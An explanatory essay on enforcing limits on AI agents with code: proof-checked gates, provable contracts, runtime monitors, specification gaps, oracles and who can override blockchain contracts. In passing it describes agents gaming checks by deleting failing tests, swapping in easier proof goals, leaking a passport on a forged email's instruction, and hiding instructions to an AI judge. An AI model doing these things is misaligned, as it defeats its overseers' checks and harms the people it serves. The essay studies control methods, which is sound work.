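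The family's gate earlier refused a booking for up to 900 euros when the agent had already committed 1,200. Some of the outcomes in the tool model break the cap, so the obligation is false and the agent can't prove it. If the room costs at most 750, the total can't exceed 1,950, which is within the cap, and the proof takes one line of arithmetic. But if the contract hides the exact amount committed, and the agent knows only that it lies between 1,200 and 1,300, the agent must prove the obligation for every amount in that range. With 1,300 committed, the total could reach 2,050, which breaks the cap, so the Airlock refuses this room too.

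The state can change while the agent works on its proof, so the Airlock keeps checking it in what the framework calls control steps. The agent specifies how many control steps its proof allows for, and must prove that the action would still be safe after any change that could occur during those steps. If more steps than that pass, the Airlock no longer accepts the request.

The agent writes its *proof* in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. The agent can use any help, including another AI that specialises in proofs. A small program called the *checker* goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise the Airlock blocks it, and the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

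An ordinary gate has to work out whether to allow each action, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate on the spot, and someone has to identify in advance every situation in which an allowed action could do harm. The Airlock leaves that work to the agent, which must supply a proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, just as it is easier to check a solved puzzle than to solve it. The clauses can therefore be any precise statements, including some that no general procedure could decide.

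In the example session, the agent first tries to book the hotel that pays its owner a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so there is no proof. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Later, a forged email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock rejects the request because the stranger is not on the list. Like the family's own gate, the Airlock does not depend on knowing why the agent misbehaves.

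The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and either the agent's accepted proof or an earlier proof about the Airlock's own control steps guarantees that each later operation keeps them true. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning or goals, so the theorem covers malicious agents as well as honest ones. Another theorem shows that if the contract has a deadline, either the payment or the refund procedure begins by then.

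### The seven assumptions

For the clauses to stay true in the state that the Airlock reads and records, the theorem needs four assumptions:

1. *Sound checking.* If the checker accepts a proof, the statement really is true.
2. *Coverage.* The tool models include every state that the actions can actually produce, even for a moment.
3. *Initialization and control.* The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock's own control steps never break them.
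4. *Execution integrity.* The Airlock runs as designed, and the action it carries out is the one that the agent proved safe.

The family cares about its money and its passport, which are outside the Airlock's records. To protect those, the theorem needs two more:

5. *Fidelity.* The records keep describing the world correctly.
6. *Adequacy.* If the records satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the sense that the parties have defined.

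The last assumption extends the result to every agent:

7. *Isolation.* The agent can affect the world only by making requests to the Airlock.

None of these requires the agent to be honest or competent. Isolation also saves work, because engineers can examine the tools once, with no agent running, and rely on the result for every agent that uses them later. A family that hires a different agency, for example, would not have to repeat the check.

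The family no longer has to trust the agent, but it still has to trust the payment company to respect its limits, the hotel's booking service to report correctly, the machine that runs the Airlock, and whoever wrote the tool models. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that the parties record which assumptions somebody has proved, which ones a named party answers for, which risks they have reduced by testing or monitoring, and which they simply accept.

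The DAO shows how much a proof depends on what the tool model covers. A clause requiring the fund to hold enough ether for its remaining tokens would have blocked the nested withdrawals, provided that the model of a payment allowed for the recipient's program calling back before the payment had finished. The DAO's developers overlooked this possibility when they wrote the code. If they had also written the tool model, they might well have overlooked it there, and the attacker could then have supplied a valid proof and taken the money.

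The framework is also new. Its mathematics has been checked in Lean, but later work will have to establish how often agents can find the proofs in time, and at what cost. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get anything done, since an Airlock that rejected every request would satisfy all the clauses. It covers only one agent under one contract, and it can't correct clauses that fail to express what the family wanted.

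### Proof instead of liability

Steve Omohundro, founder of the company Beneficial AI Research, had already argued for this kind of enforcement on a much larger scale in his essay *Regulating AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that thinks about as well as people do. Governments now rely mainly on liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm their products do. This works only if the victim can find out who caused the harm. An AGI could break into computers, erase the records of what it had done and disguise where it came from.

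Omohundro argues that requiring a person to approve every action would not solve the problem. Like Carlson, he considers people too slow to keep up with such a system, and he adds that it could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He wants people to set the rules in advance and leave enforcement to *provable contracts*, which he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. An AI submits each action with a proof that the action follows the rules, and the contract carries it out only if the proof is correct. Several AIs and people could take part in the same contract, for example in an auction or an election. Contracts could also limit what other contracts allow.

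The most persuasive part of the argument is that a proof is just as good from a source nobody trusts. An AI that wants to deceive people can write a misleading explanation, but it can't write a correct proof of a false statement. People can therefore use a very capable AI's abilities against the problem those abilities create. The checker can also be tiny. Omohundro mentions one with 708 lines of code. The DAO's program wasn't much longer, and it shows that short code can have bugs. But the same checker can serve thousands of contracts, so far more people have a reason to examine it than ever examined The DAO.

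Omohundro acknowledges that somebody would first have to turn the safety rules of physics, engineering, economics and other fields into mathematics, which would take enormous effort even with AI to help. The computers that check the proofs would also have to be secure, which is hard when an attacker physically possesses them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, which comments on the SCONE-bench results, Schneier (2025) called smart contracts "a dumb idea" and a human process a security feature. The rescue of The DAO's money supports this view. Omohundro's objection applies mostly to people who approve actions. An AI gains less by manipulating someone who can only stop or delay an action, because the action still needs a valid proof.

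### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate with no bugs cannot enforce every rule. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a mechanism that watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where any violation occurs at a definite point in the run. "Never spend more than 2,000 euros" is one, because a particular payment takes the total over the cap, and the gate can refuse that payment.

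"Eventually book a hotel" is what computer scientists call a *liveness property*, rather than a safety property. The gate can never detect that the agent has broken this rule, because however long the agent has gone without booking a hotel, it could still book one tomorrow. Nor can the gate enforce the rule by stopping actions, since that doesn't get a hotel booked.

Adding a deadline sometimes avoids this problem. "Close the contract within thirty days" is a safety property, and the Airlock can enforce it because it already holds the money that it may have to refund. But this works only for things the enforcing program controls. For example, a gate could block a request to delete an AI's stored parameters, but it could not make anyone pay for the storage. The problem therefore matters more for protections for an AI than for restrictions on it, since many protections require people to do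 something.

The gate also has to detect the violation, which may not be visible in any single action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that helps a car recognise moving objects. One step estimates the camera's own motion, and a later step uses the estimate to separate moving pedestrians and vehicles from the background. The rules require a check on the estimate before anything uses it, but in the recorded run the agent skipped this check. Each action was allowed by itself and the final file had the correct format, but a car relying on that file could have treated a pedestrian as part of the background.

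VIGIL keeps a record of what the agent has done and compares each new request with the whole record. In 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8 percent of the violations, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. It also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of software packages that companies such as NVIDIA have published for agents.

These are good results for a detector but not a guarantee, since VIGIL missed about one violation in 24. Its central logical check is exact, so the misses probably come from the earlier steps, which turn English rules into formal ones and raw computer logs into a list of events. VIGIL can also check only what the agent does through its tools. If the agent runs a script, the record doesn't include what the script computes internally.

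### Where verified systems fail

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the system can differ from the description. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and others of failures in formally verified systems. The failures were in the specifications and in the places where verified code interacted with unverified code or services.

Each of the seven assumptions describes such a place. If the agent could replace the hotel's name after the checker accepted the proof, the Airlock would book a hotel that nobody had proved anything about, even though the checker worked correctly. If the agent could also delete emails directly, the Airlock might rely on records that no longer matched the mailbox. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, without any tool call disclosing it.

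A proof about a program can also fail because of the hardware. Such proofs normally assume that memory keeps what the program stores in it, but Omohundro points out that in some common memory chips, certain access patterns can flip nearby bits. He proposes also proving that the program never uses those patterns. This works only for weaknesses that have already been discovered and described.

Proof therefore makes the problem much smaller but does not eliminate it. The family can have experts check a list of specific claims about tools, machines and companies, instead of worrying about every possible trick by any agent. If one of those claims is wrong, the constraint can still fail, and the proof will not reveal the error.

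### The cryptography underneath

Nearly every system described so far also relies on cryptography. A blockchain identifies an account's owner by a *digital signature*, which only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce but anyone can check. If an attacker could forge signatures, even a flawless escrow contract would accept a forged instruction and pay out the deposit. The Airlock also depends on signatures, which the family uses to confirm over the internet that the machine is running the software they inspected.

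Cryptographers usually have no proof that a signature scheme is secure. They trust it because many people have tried for years to break it and failed, so a new idea can weaken it at any time. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had told the US government about them and see no immediate threat to the public.

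The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the weaknesses break the algorithms completely or only undermine some assumptions behind them. People online quickly speculated that the signatures used by banks and cryptocurrencies were already broken. The statement does not support that, but it does not rule out a serious problem with one of those signatures.

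The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the *post-quantum* standards that NIST has adopted, which are newer algorithms that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. But Johnson also describes a separate paper in which Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM. These weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to abandon the algorithms, and the US National Security Agency still plans to use ML-KEM. Even so, it would be unwise to build a constraint meant to last for decades on the assumption that these algorithms will never need replacing.

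Code cannot make this replacement by itself. Somebody has to decide that the old algorithm is no longer good enough, choose a new one and persuade everyone who depends on the old one to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI control their own computers, so they can order the change. Even so, they expect it to take until the first half of 2027, a target they moved up from several years away.

On a blockchain, nobody can give that order. EconoTimes' *Nine Bitcoin Core Contributors Make Quantum-Resistant Signatures a Top Priority* (2026) reports that nine developers of Bitcoin's main software plan to publish draft proposals for new signatures by the end of January 2027. The network would then have to agree to change its rules. Wallet makers, exchanges and companies that store coins for others would have to update their systems, and holders would have to move their coins to accounts with new keys. People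 who have lost their keys, or who never hear about the change, cannot move their coins.

A smart contract that nobody can alter has the same problem. If its code sends the money to an account secured by an old key, it will keep doing so after the old signatures have become easy to forge, because the protection against tampering also prevents anyone from repairing the contract.

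## Checking that the rule says what was meant

Suppose the family's gate has no bugs and nobody can forge a signature. The gate then enforces its specification exactly, including any mistakes in it. The family still has to choose the right rule and express it precisely, and the gate still has to receive true information.

### Theft as a gap between code and intent

Two days after the attack on The DAO, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, sorted the known failures of Ethereum contracts by cause. In some, programmers had mixed up variable or function names. In others, they had put information that should have been secret on a public ledger, such as the number a casino used to generate its random results. Another category was loopholes so subtle that people disagreed about whether they were bugs.

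Buterin argued that all of these were differences between what the code did and what people intended, and that without such a difference there is no theft. If a fund's members want anyone who finds a certain trick to have their money, then whoever takes it has received a donation. The code is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell a theft from a donation by reading it.

Buterin doubted that anyone could fully carry out the obvious remedy, which is to write the intention down as well. He credited AI researchers with the best explanation of why. Under the names "complexity of value" and "fragility of value", they had argued that people care about more things than they can list, so any list leaves out some case. A very capable AI makes this worse because it considers ways to reach its goal that people would never think of. In Buterin's example, an AI told to cure cancer gets most of the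 way with medicine, then eliminates the remaining cases by killing everyone. If its instructions forbid killing, it freezes everyone instead, on the grounds that it could still wake them up.

Rules about money lead to the same kind of regress. A rule that nobody may take 10,000 ether out of the fund would also block a payment the members had approved for useful work. The designer can add an exception for approved payments, but an attacker might manipulate the vote, so the designer has to define a fair vote. Buterin concluded that nobody can prove a contract "fair", and that a long enough list of fairness conditions might itself contain a bug.

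This shows that no specification covers everything people care about, though one may still cover everything important for the job at hand. Buterin thought narrower guarantees were worth proving, for example that a trader who sends in one kind of token will either get the agreed amount of another or be able to take everything back. He also recommended precautions in case the specification is wrong, including waiting periods and an expiry date after which an owner can do anything with what remains in the contract.

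Buterin returned to the subject in February 2026, defining security as reducing the difference between what a user wants and what a system does, according to *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users* (Okoth, 2026). Even "send Bob one ether" is hard to express fully. EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent* points out that the software receives only an address, which the user may have copied wrongly or which may no longer belong to Bob, and that the network may have split in two. Buterin proposes that users should express what they want in several overlapping ways, and that the software should act only if those expressions all agree. For example, a wallet can show the simulated result of a payment and ask the user to confirm it.

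*A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, May 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical proof. A proof can show that a program matches a specification, but nobody can put a human intention into a computer for comparison. Proof therefore helps most when the goal is much simpler than the program. Some cryptographic software, for example, is extremely complicated but only has to show that another program really produced a certain output. Buterin also describes failures, including a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code for a processor) that could produce invalid instructions, as researchers found in 2011. Its specification set no limit on the size of a certain number because its developers assumed another program would catch numbers that were too large.

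Buterin also used an AI system that replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* prevents this substitution because the Airlock, rather than the agent, derives what must be proved from the contract. But any mistake in the contract then carries over into what the agent has to prove.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long studied the same difficulty. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes this as an ideal, and notes that contracts written this way become complex and strange. Besides the unforeseen events Szabo pointed to, a contract can depend on something no court could verify, such as how hard an employee tried.

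Real contracts therefore leave gaps, which people fill through custom, concern for their reputations and, if necessary, the courts. For example, if two American merchants agree on a sale but forget to set a price, commercial law supplies a reasonable one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this to training AI systems. A designer often trains an AI with a *reward function*, a formula that gives each result a score for the AI to maximise. The designer is like an employer, and the reward function like the employment contract. The reward function is incomplete in the same way because the designer cannot score every situation in advance.

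"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room where a vase is in the way. A human worker would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because the worker knows that the employer would object and that other people would side with the employer. The robot loses no reward by breaking the vase, so it takes the direct route. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but that penalty won't protect other fragile objects.

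Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that could fill such gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding community would take for granted. This approach relies on the AI's judgement, whereas a gate enforced by code is meant to work even when that judgement is bad. If the research succeeds, a gate will have less to block, but if it fails, enforcement will still depend entirely on what the gate's written rules cover.

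Gates and contracts also differ in what happens when a situation isn't covered. Under a contract, the question stays open until the parties or a judge settles it. A program either allows everything its rules don't forbid or refuses everything they don't permit. The first default lets the robot break the vase. The second stops the robot whenever it meets something unexpected, which protects the vase but could leave a family stranded at an airport because the gate has no rule for rebooking a cancelled flight.

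### Grimmelmann on ambiguity

In *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2019) argues that code can be ambiguous as well as incomplete, and that smart contracts "do not eliminate ambiguity — they hide it". In ordinary language, two people can read a word such as "suitable" differently. An instruction in a programming language seems to have only one meaning, which is whatever the computer does when it runs it, but people still have to agree on what the computer should do. On a blockchain, each participant applies the rules of the language separately, and a result counts only because the others run compatible software and get the same result.

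The DAO is the clearest example. After the hard fork, its original code was on both ledgers, but the attacker had the ether on one and the investors had it on the other, so nobody could have worked out from the code who owned the money.

Smaller changes can have similar effects. Some Ethereum contracts limit the recipient of a payment to 2,300 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. If the community raises the gas charge for a common operation, as it has done several times, a recipient contract that used to stay within the limit may exceed it. The payment then fails, although nobody has changed either contract.

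Grimmelmann accepts that smart contracts may still be more predictable than legal ones. Participants in a blockchain agree on the result of nearly every transaction, and this kind of ambiguity usually appears only when something has gone badly wrong. But preventing such rare disasters may be the main reason to constrain an AI. A gate on a single company's server does not require a whole community to agree, but its meaning then depends on which software that company decides to run.

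### Rules that are simple

None of this seems very relevant to a spending cap, because the family can check whether a total is above 2,000 euros without a theory of human values.

This reply is largely right. The family still has to settle some definitions, such as whether a refundable deposit counts, or what happens if a hotel charges in Swiss francs and the exchange rate moves. The travel contract by Ciliberto and colleagues handles much of this by counting everything the agent has committed to spend, including fees, rather than only what has left the account. If a definition is slightly wrong, the family will probably lose a few euros. The gate also makes the payments itself, so it doesn't rely on the agent to report the total.

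The cap is simple because it limits the damage without describing a good holiday. An agent could stay within it and still book three nights above a nightclub. Limits on an AI's computing power, a list of people it may send files to, and a delay on large payments are similarly easy to state, and each prevents one type of harm.

"Do not help anyone build a weapon" is much harder to turn into code, because whether an answer helps depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they plan to do. The arguments about intent and incomplete contracts apply to this kind of rule, as they do to many of the things people want from a very capable AI. Simple limits also achieve less as an AI becomes more capable, since it can do more with the same 2,000 euros.

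### A holiday that satisfies the contract

Several simple rules together can also miss their purpose. Ciliberto and colleagues write out their travel contract as a formula. If each booking is a triple (*h*, *n*, *m*) for a hotel, a night and an amount, then three conditions must be true at every moment:

- spent ≤ 2,000
- everyone who has received the passport is on the approved list, which contains only the consulate
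- for every booking (*h*, *n*, *m*), rating(*h*) ≥ 7

The agent reaches its goal when visa = granted and, for each night *n* from 1 to 3, there is a booking (*h*, *n*, *m*) for some hotel *h* and amount *m*.

Now suppose that the agent makes these bookings:

| Night | City | Rating | Amount in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon | 8 | 600 |
| 2 | Dublin | 7 | 650 |
| 3 | Istanbul | 9 | 700 |

The total is 600 + 650 + 700 = 1,950 euros, and each hotel has a rating of at least 7. If the agent sends the passport only to the consulate and the consulate grants the visa, every condition is true. The agent can prove this with simple arithmetic. The Airlock therefore approves the bookings and pays the agency its 300 euros without asking the family.

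The family now has to cross Europe twice in three days, with 50 euros left in the budget and a visa that may be valid in only one of the three countries. The formula doesn't include the hotels' locations, and the AI model rates each hotel separately, so even perfectly accurate ratings would not prevent this. Ciliberto and colleagues themselves describe a similar case, in which the dates and destinations of a flight and a hotel don't match.

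The family could add a condition that any two booked hotels must be in the same city. This would rule out the bookings in the table, but also a walking holiday with a different inn each night. The condition must be true at every moment, so if a Lisbon hotel cancelled the second night and the rest of the city was full, the agent could not book a room in nearby Sintra until it had cancelled the other nights. The condition would still allow three different hotels in Lisbon, and the family would have to pack every morning. The family could easily fix each problem once somebody had thought of it.

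Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems called *formalizers* to look for such problems before anyone signs. A formalizer would write the conditions, explain them in ordinary language, and search for results that satisfy them but that the parties might not want. It could show the family the trip through three cities and ask whether that would be acceptable.

Showing people examples of what a contract allows is promising because they can often recognise a bad result even if they could not have written a rule against it. It would work less well for a limit on an AI doing specialised research, where the reader might not realise that an example was dangerous. The formalizer can also show only a few of the many results that a contract allows. Contract templates that people have already reviewed would help too, since later families would benefit from the problems that earlier ones had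 found. Nobody has yet tested how well either method captures what people want.

Automatic payment makes mistakes in the specification more expensive. With an ordinary contract, the family could refuse to pay and argue that no reasonable person would call this a three-night holiday. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* removes that option because a dishonest client could use it to avoid paying for good work. The family can still complain to the agency or sue it, but only after the agency has the money.

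### Who turns a policy into code

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often people write rules for coding agents that software could enforce as written. The study examined 64 popular software projects that include written instructions for such agents. It divided the instructions into 2,116 statements and counted 1,361 of them as policies, meaning that they required, prohibited or placed a condition on something the agent might do. Of these policies, 1,127 (83 percent) involved files, commands or network connections. The other 17 percent concerned matters such as reasoning or style that software can't observe on the computer.

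But only 26.4 percent of those 1,127 policies contained everything needed to enforce them. "Never push to main directly" was complete because it makes clear both the command and the protected version of the project. "Run the full test suite before committing" lacks the command that runs the tests in that project, and "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on whether somebody has given approval during the current task. About 298 of the 1,361 policies, or 22 percent, were both observable and complete.

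AI agents did most of the classification, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. The policies were also everyday working instructions, and developers would presumably write a limit on a dangerous AI with more care. Even so, the result weakens the reply that many useful rules are simple. These rules were short and probably clear to their readers, but most relied on the reader to fill something in.

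ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, has the agent translate a policy into a precise rule, which the computer's operating system then enforces. For example, the system can block the agent from saving a change to the project's history until the command "go test" has finished successfully. This helps a well-meaning agent that might otherwise forget to run the tests. But an agent that wanted to get around the rule could delete the failing tests so that the command would succeed.

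The system therefore treats rules differently depending on who supplied them. The agent cannot weaken rules that the user or the platform loads before it starts. Rules that the agent writes for itself count only as help with compliance. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, AI-generated safety rules loaded beforehand prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running the program "git" doesn't stop an agent that writes its own version. The person who wrote such a rule probably meant to prohibit what git does, whichever program does it.

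Research on enforcement has mostly ignored mistakes by the people who write the rules. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism assumes a correct policy from a trustworthy author. None of the papers examined what happens when a policy's author allows too much by mistake, writes contradictory rules, or gives an agent broad access because narrower access would take longer to set up.

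The closest evidence comes from ShellSieve, a tool described in one of those papers. Its developers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published and used a language model to look for ways around them. Between 69 and 98.6 percent of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of trick. Rashidi thinks it plausible that badly written policies create at least as much risk as weak enforcement, but nobody has measured this directly.

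The author of a rule may also be dishonest. If the travel agency drafts the contract, it could deliberately leave out the condition about the city. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that one party may propose conditions that are logically consistent but unexpectedly favourable to itself, and they recommend reviewing the agreement as a whole. A proof would not protect against this, because it would show only that the agency had followed conditions it chose for its own benefit.

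### Where the facts come from

Even a well-written rule depends on accurate information. The gate can calculate the family's spending from its own records, but it relies on outside reports of whether a hotel has confirmed a booking or a consulate has granted a visa. The escrow contract depended on the courier's record in the same way. Programmers call this dependence the *oracle problem*. Cryptography can show which service sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it can't show that the message is true.

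Ciliberto and colleagues are careful about how much a record can establish. A hotel website that shows a free room does not prove that the room is reserved, and a search that runs out of time does not prove that there was nothing to find. A contract designer can reduce the problem by requiring less, such as that the hotel has sent a confirmation rather than that it will provide the room. The rule is then easier to check but further from what the family wants.

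Disputes in *prediction markets* show how difficult it can be to settle even a public fact. In these markets, people bet on future events and a smart contract pays the winners. One of the largest, Polymarket, settles many of its bets through an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and the others lose part of their stake.

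In 2025, Polymarket offered a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had avoided suits since the Russian invasion of 2022. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit, though other people disagreed. The rules of the bet referred to a consensus of credible reporting but did not define a suit. Trading had exceeded 100 million dollars. The token holders who voted to settle the dispute decided that he had not worn a suit, and the contract paid those who had bet that he wouldn't. Some of the losers complained that large token holders could vote on bets in which they had money.

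Everybody had seen the photographs, but the rules did not define "suit", so UMA's voters had to decide what the word meant as well as report what had happened. They settled its meaning as a court might have done, but they did not have to give reasons or stay out of cases in which they had an interest. The reward also encouraged them to vote for whatever they expected the others to choose. That will normally be the truth when the answer is obvious, because each voter can expect the others to recognise it, but when the answer is unclear, a large holder's known opinion may be a better guide to how the majority will vote.

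A price feed can also fail by accurately reporting a price that an attacker has just created by trading. A contract that relies on the feed will then lend or pay out too much.

### AI judges

A smart contract can't tell whether an AI agent's work, such as a financial report, is any good, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI judge as the oracle. The judge would receive the report and the contract's terms, such as which data the agent was not allowed to use or which principles it had to follow, and return a pass or a fail. The contract would then pay the agent or, after a fail, withhold payment and call for human or automated oversight. They also suggest requiring an agent to put down a deposit before it takes on a risky task, and to lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

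An AI judge can enforce rules that nobody can write as a formula, such as "the hotel must suit a family with small children". This would fill some of the gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. But enforcement then depends on a language model again, and the family chose a gate over a prompt because a hostile email can mislead a model. A judge could also be misled, because it has to read material from the agent it is judging, and the agent could hide instructions to the judge in its report.

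Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger. They want independent bodies to provide judges that are protected against manipulation and strictly tested for performance. It may be reasonable to trust those bodies and the people who design the tests, but the parties would have to do so, and would no longer be relying on code alone.

The expert in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is a more limited kind of judge. The parties choose a model and a prompt when they sign, and agree to treat the model's answers as true for the purposes of the contract. Neither side can replace it after an unwelcome answer, and the contract stops the agent from asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence. But a hotel that knows the model can test descriptions on its own copy until one is rated 7, and then publish only that one. The agent's proof will show that the recorded rating is 7, even if the hotel is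 bad.

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deceptive examples before signing, and deciding in advance what evidence it will see and when new evidence can change its answer. The family could also insist on reviews from confirmed guests, which would be harder for the hotel to fake than its own description.

A second AI could check the first, but the same trick might fool both. Buterin's advice, Okoth reports, is that nobody should rely on a language model alone to determine what a user wants, though it can provide one signal among several. The benefit depends on how similar the signals are. Suppose that three checks each approve 10 percent of bad hotels and reject 5 percent of good ones, and that the gate books a hotel only if all three approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a bad hotel passes is

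0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. The chance that a good hotel passes is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the gate now rejects roughly one good hotel in seven. If the three checks are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes, one bad hotel in ten still passes, exactly as with a single check. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their layers of safeguards to work best if they tend to fail for different reasons. An agent that deliberately looks for a description that fools all three checks would do better than these figures suggest.

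Combining different kinds of evidence, such as an AI's rating, past guests' scores and a person's opinion, therefore makes sense. Ciliberto and colleagues allow a human reviewer to act as the expert. The gate could book automatically when the other checks agree and the price is low, and refer only the remaining hotels to the family. A person would decide those cases, so code alone would enforce only part of the contract.

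## Finding out who can override the code

Even when a constraint has sound code, a well-chosen rule and true inputs, somebody may be able to change it or override its result. People who advertise a constraint as automatic seldom list everyone who can do this. A reader can usually identify those who can by starting at the program and working outward, asking at each point who could stop the payment or action.

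### Everyone who could stop one escrow

In the earlier example of the escrow for the machine, suppose the buyer deposits 50,000 dollars in USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and promises to exchange for dollars. The contract runs on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

- *The keyholders.* If the developer kept an admin key that needs four of seven signatures, four people can redirect the deposit.
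- *The token's issuer.* Circle can block any account that holds USDC, including the contract's own account. It needs nobody else's agreement.
- *The upgrade council.* Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people, and nine of them can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. The council stepped in after an attack on an application called Kelp in April 2026, an intervention that a law firm's article, Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, calls surprising. It did so again that autumn to recover 30 million dollars linked to a theft from the exchange Binance, according to Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.
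- *The validators.* Ethereum's validators could adopt a fork that changes the result, but a very large number of them would have to agree.
- *The exchanges.* An exchange can't reverse the payment, but it can refuse to turn the seller's tokens into dollars.

The useful figure is the smallest number of people who could together block or change the result. It takes four for the admin key, nine for the council and one for Circle, so the figure here is one. Requiring more signatures on the admin key would not help the seller against Circle.

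The count should include each independent person or company only once, because one company can run many computers. On networks built with the Cosmos software, for example, validators holding more than two thirds of the voting power must approve each new block. If 21 validators have equal power, 15 must approve, so any seven can halt the network by switching off their machines. If one company runs seven validators, it can halt the network alone. To change the ledger, at least 15 of the 21 have to run the altered software.

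### How many networks can freeze funds

Security researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 blockchains using AI, then checked by hand. They found code for freezing users' funds in 16 of the blockchains. ForkLog names the 16, which include BNB Chain, Aptos and Sui, and lists 19 more that could add the function quickly.

The 16 networks block accounts in three ways, according to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. Some write a public list of blocked accounts into their software. In others, validators load a private list from a settings file that outsiders can't read. The third method uses a smart contract to keep the list on the ledger. A user can inspect a public list before depositing anything, but may learn of a private one only when a payment fails.

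Bybit had reason to be interested in freezing, because thieves had taken about 1.5 billion dollars from it that February. Its figure also undercounts the networks where people can override the code, because validators who can agree to install new software don't need a freezing function in the old one. Neither of ForkLog's lists includes Ethereum, whose miners reversed The DAO theft in 2016, or Cronos, whose validators erased almost two hours of history nine months after Bybit's report.

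Token issuers can freeze their tokens even where the network itself has no such function. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about 6.36 billion dollars from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, froze 971 million dollars 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. The thieves still held about 2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

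The thieves had expected the freezes. Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, writes that they sold their tokens for ether within the hour, though this cost them up to a quarter of the value. Santi, an economist who criticises the issuers, also cites an estimate that Tether had unfrozen only 3.6 percent of the addresses it froze in 2025. This could mean that Tether was nearly always right, or that owners whose addresses it froze by mistake could not get their cases heard. Plaintiffs in two New York lawsuits accuse Tether of wrongful freezes, which it disputes.

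### Cronos discards two hours

Cronos is a blockchain that the exchange Crypto.com launched in 2021. Its largest lending application, Tectonic, held about $122 million, nearly half of all the money on the network. Tectonic lent coins to anyone who left collateral worth more than the loan, and used a price feed to value the collateral.

On 30 August 2026, an attacker deposited 5 million dollars, bought large amounts of Tectonic's rarely traded token, TONIC, and pushed its price up almost 300-fold in a few minutes, and the feed rose with it. The attacker then used TONIC as collateral to borrow 120.4 million dollars in other coins, which was everything Tectonic had available to lend.

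Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs the next two hours from a copy of the ledger. Three minutes after the theft, the attacker began sending money to Ethereum through a *bridge*, a service that takes coins on one blockchain and pays out the equivalent on another. Cronos's team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes. The validators halted the network 103 minutes after the theft, which was 83 seconds after the attacker's last transfer went through.

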